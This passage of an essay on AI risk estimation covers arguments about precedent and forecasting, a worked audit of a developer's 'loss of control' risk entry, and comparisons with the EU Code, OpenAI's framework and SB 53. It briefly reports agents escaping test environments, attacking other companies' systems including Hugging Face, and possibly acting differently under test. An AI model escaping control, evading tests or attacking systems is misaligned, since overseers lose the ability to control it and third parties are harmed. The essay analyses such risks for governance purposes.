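Narayanan and Kapoor made a version of this objection in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They argued that a forecaster can justify a probability only by counting similar past events, calculating from a theory, or offering a personal judgement. For human extinction caused by AI, they find no similar events and no adequate theory. Among existential risks, they make an exception for asteroid impacts. Scientists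 have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

Earthquakes are also purely physical, but physics was less decisive for them than in the asteroid example. Kagan and Jackson's estimates for subduction zones varied widely, and the official mapmakers set their maximum far too low even though they also knew how fast the plates moved. Still, physics made it possible for a critic to find the error in advance.

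The speed of a tectonic plate roughly determines how much strain its earthquakes must release over the centuries. No comparable theory sets a total for the harm that AI will do, so nobody can calculate how much is overdue.

Seismologists can't set off a magnitude 9 earthquake to see what happens to a power plant. An AI developer, however, can put an agent in the same test environment a thousand times and count how often it escapes. The results can lower an estimate as well as raise it. In a RAND study that Carpenter and colleagues cite, researchers played attackers planning a biological attack, and a language model made little appreciable difference to their plans. Experiments like these apply only to the models tested, and an agent may behave differently if it recognises a test. Developers can use them to measure how often one step succeeds, but not how often somebody will attempt the whole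 sequence. The analogy with tsunamis therefore holds in that a short record is weak evidence for both, but it fails when an analyst needs a number to use instead.

### Aliens and other possible disasters

Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All* that he would rank human extinction by AI with aliens landing tomorrow. Neither is impossible, he said, but nobody runs around worrying about aliens. The comparison exposes a gap in the argument, because its four steps work equally well for aliens. No landing is on record, but the record is short, so the absence of landings proves little.

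The earthquake off Fukushima, unlike an alien landing, had partial precedents. Earthquakes of the size that TEPCO's engineers modelled in 2008 had already struck to the north and south on the same trench. House prices had also fallen before UBS's losses, though not during the short life of the securities the bank held. Each disaster involved familiar events in a new place or a new combination. Some parts of an AI catastrophe have also occurred. In 2026, agents left their test environment, cooperated in an attack and broke into other companies' systems. But no group of agents is publicly known to have kept itself running while people were seriously trying to shut it down.

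An analyst can therefore ask which steps of a scenario people have observed and which are conjecture. This test rules out scenarios about aliens, but it would also have ruled out some real dangers. An atomic bomb would have failed it in 1937, because nobody had yet discovered nuclear fission.

The filter doesn't limit what people might spend on the scenarios that remain. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. Preventing it would be worth up to $100 billion if its probability were 1 in 1,000, and up to $100 million if it were 1 in a million. Nobody can tell from the evidence which probability is closer to the truth, so whoever picks the probability also picks the budget. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss makes even the smallest probability decisive. People can also imagine terrible consequences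 of restricting AI, such as cures that nobody finds, so there can be very large losses on both sides.

Some measures are worth taking at either probability. In this example, a $20 million project to isolate test machines would be worth its cost at both if it prevented the catastrophe, while a $10 billion halt to training would be worth its cost only at the higher one. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even if the risk is negligible.

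### Can anyone use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that policymakers should not use estimates of extinction risk at all. In September 2026, their *At a glance* still listed the 2024 essay among their foundational work. They have good reason to distrust the figures. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI specialists put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* complained that journalists reported this figure while hardly questioning where it came from.

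One reply is that analysts can find similar past events if they search more broadly. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) tried several ways of doing this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can. The starting estimates for human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas Groff concluded that concern about AGI is not just speculation. That seems right, but such a wide range also supports the complaint that these estimates are unreliable.

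Another reply is to trust forecasters with good track records. In the AI as Normal Technology essay, Narayanan and Kapoor calculated that track records can't expose people who exaggerate small risks. They imagined a perfect forecaster and a second one who is equally good but never gives a probability below ε, here 1%. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the average scores differ by only about ε², while the variance of a single score is about 0.1. To tell the two apart, the random error in the average has to be much smaller than the difference:

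$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1}{N}} \ll \varepsilon^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N \sim \frac{1}{\varepsilon^4} = 10^8$$

That comes to a hundred million forecasts, because only one question in a hundred concerns an event rarer than 1%. If the organisers asked only about very rare and unrelated events, 300 questions would be enough. A forecaster who gave each event a 1% chance would expect three to happen, and if those estimates were right, the chance that none did would be only 5%. Such a test can therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks, contrary to the essay. But a forecaster who does well on coups and epidemics may still know nothing useful about AI, so the lack of similar events remains a problem.

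Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. A footnote to the essay partly answers this objection by placing the burden of evidence on people who want governments to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable rule for making laws, but the claim that restrictions are dangerous still needs its own evidence.

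In September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan admitted that they had been too confident that developers would take basic precautions, and that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. AI Futures Project had warned in 2025 that the least cautious users would set the pace of adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan still reject the idea that rogue agents bring an endless list of risks, and want society to identify specific dangers and defend against each one. They now think that nobody can be certain AI will favour cyberattackers over defenders, but that there is enough evidence to act urgently.

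### Who has to prove what

That view of cyberattacks is close to the part of the argument from tsunamis and banks that holds for AI. Nobody has recorded a cyber catastrophe caused by AI, but Kapoor and Narayanan don't treat that as a reason to wait. They base their view on smaller incidents and on what the systems can already do.

The part of the argument that holds for AI is that anyone who cites a lack of precedent to rate a risk as low should have to show that the record would probably contain the event if the risk were high. Nobody can show this for a 1,000-year flood with a 400-year record, and the record of the most capable AI agents is about a year long.

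The rule is compatible with the one in Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote, because the two apply to different people. A government needs more than a frightening scenario to justify banning open models, which anyone can download, and a developer needs more than a few years without a disaster to justify writing "very unlikely" in its own files. A developer without further evidence should write "unknown", take the cheap precautions and set a date for finding out. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) also calls for governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal of AI policy.

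People can't use the rule to determine whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, or to show that a pause in AI development would do more good than harm. But it does stop them from assuming the chance is low because they don't know what it is.

### What an auditor can check

Companies usually make such ratings in a *risk register*, a list of the risks an organisation recognises, with the likelihood, severity and controls for each. Governments also keep registers. Officials place the dangers in the UK's National Risk Register on a grid with bands of likelihood and impact.

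An auditor of an AI developer can't check whether a rating of "very low" is correct, because nobody has an agreed method for calculating it. But the auditor can ask how the company arrived at it:

1. Which period does the estimate cover, and which systems? A rate from customer chatbots is poor evidence about agents that can use the internet.
2. What did the company leave out, and why? The auditor needs the discarded data as well as the reasons. At Hamaoka, every wave that examiners saw was a genuine result, and Chubu's employees had hidden the rest.
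3. Was a lack of precedent the reason for the rating? The auditor can cross out every sentence that mentions the past and see whether anything still supports it.
4. What outside evidence would change the entry? If the company can't name any, the rating is an opinion that no new fact could alter.
5. Who must act on that evidence, and by when?

For the fourth question, a company can borrow a method from intelligence analysts, who agree on warning signs before a crisis. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply this method to AI systems that escape human control. They propose five levels of severity. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A*, Verma says they drew up the levels after studying patterns in how incidents unfold.

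On the fifth, McKee wants every answer to say who is responsible and by when, give a figure, and include a tested way to halt the system. The last item is easy to overlook. TEPCO had many named managers and a date for its new tsunami method, but no fixed point at which somebody had to act.

### One entry, checked

Suppose a company tests agents for office work, and its risk register has an entry for "loss of control during testing". The company rates the likelihood as very low because it saw no incidents in 40,000 test runs. The safety team owns the entry and reviews it once a year.

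The auditor first asks what "loss of control" means. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), lawmakers and companies use the term without a shared definition. The company defines it as an agent reaching a computer outside the test environment without permission.

Only 2,000 of the 40,000 runs involved agents with the tools the company now plans to use, and staff read the logs of only 100 of those. By the rule of three, a clean record of 100 runs can't rule out escapes in 3% of runs. At that rate, the 5,000 such runs the company plans next year would lead to 150 escapes. If staff read all 2,000 logs and found nothing, the upper limit would fall to 0.15%, or seven or eight escapes in the year. That is much lower, but still not what most people mean by "very low".

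The auditor then finds that the company left out twelve runs that stopped early because of faults in the test environment. Nobody checked whether an agent had caused the faults. When the auditor crosses out the sentence about 40,000 clean runs, the only support left for the rating is the environment's isolation, which the company last tested before its agents could write their own software.

| Field | As the company wrote it | After the audit |
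|---|---|---|
| Event | Loss of control during testing | An agent reaches an outside computer without permission |
| Likelihood | Very low | Unknown, possibly as high as 3% of runs |
| Basis | No incidents in 40,000 runs | None in 100 logs, with 1,900 logs and 12 faulty runs still to check |
| What would change it | Blank | An escape in 300 deliberate attempts, or a report of one at another developer |
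| Who acts, and when | Safety team, yearly review | Anna Berg, head of agent testing, checks all the logs by 31 March and can halt the tests |
| Until then | Nothing further | No internet access for test machines |

If none of 300 deliberate attempts succeeds, the company can say that the chance of success per attempt is probably below 1% for that model. Berg would also have to halt the tests once as a drill, to show that she can. The new entry is still incomplete, because an escape is only a precursor and the company has no estimate of the chance that one would lead to a catastrophe.

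### The EU Code, company frameworks and California's law

The rules that now apply to developers cover parts of these checks. In July 2025 the European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers also publish their own frameworks, and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's is one of the more explicit about what it leaves out.

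| Check | EU Code | OpenAI's framework | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period and systems | Past incidents are one suggested source | Mainly tests of ability | Developer chooses the method |
| What is left out | Four risks are compulsory | Published criteria for tracking a risk | Legal definition of catastrophic risk |
| Lack of precedent | Precautionary principle in the preamble | A plausible path to harm is enough | Risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
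| What would change it | Developer lists conditions that would undermine its reasoning | Set levels of ability | Review at least once a year |
| Who acts, and when | Responsibilities by role | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal group | Incident reports within 15 days |

The Code comes closest to imposing the burden of proof described above. Its signatories must assess four risks, even if they have never occurred: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The preamble endorses precaution where scientific data are too poor for a full assessment. Before releasing a model, a developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold, which is nearly the same as the fourth check.

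The Code is weaker on how companies should arrive at their risk estimates. Signatories have to model risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define these methods and that there is no agreement on what they are. Companies usually need independent outside evaluators, unless they can show that a new model is as safe as an earlier one. An auditor should look at that exemption first because it relies on precedent.

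OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk include that it must be plausible, severe and measurable. A risk is plausible if somebody can describe how the AI's abilities could lead to the harm, so an unprecedented risk can qualify, but a lack of measurements can still exclude it. In April 2025 OpenAI put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards on a separate list for further research, because they did not yet meet the criteria. Fifteen months later its agents attacked Hugging Face. Putting these risks on the main list might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI's decision resembles TEPCO's choice in 2008 to ask for more study. To its credit, OpenAI published the list and its reasons, which TEPCO did not do.

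Under California's SB 53, a risk must be foreseeable to count as catastrophic. Japanese judges disagreed for years about whether the 2011 tsunami was foreseeable, and an AI developer could argue that an event without precedent wasn't. But SB 53 explicitly covers some unprecedented events, including an AI evading its developer's control. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that called a risk "very low" based on 100 logs might find it hard to defend that statement as reasonable.

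SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require an outside audit. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

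None of the three sets of rules requires a company to publish its register or to name the person who must act on each entry. A developer could do both without waiting for a law. McKee examined fifty older mechanisms of control and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted before the others.
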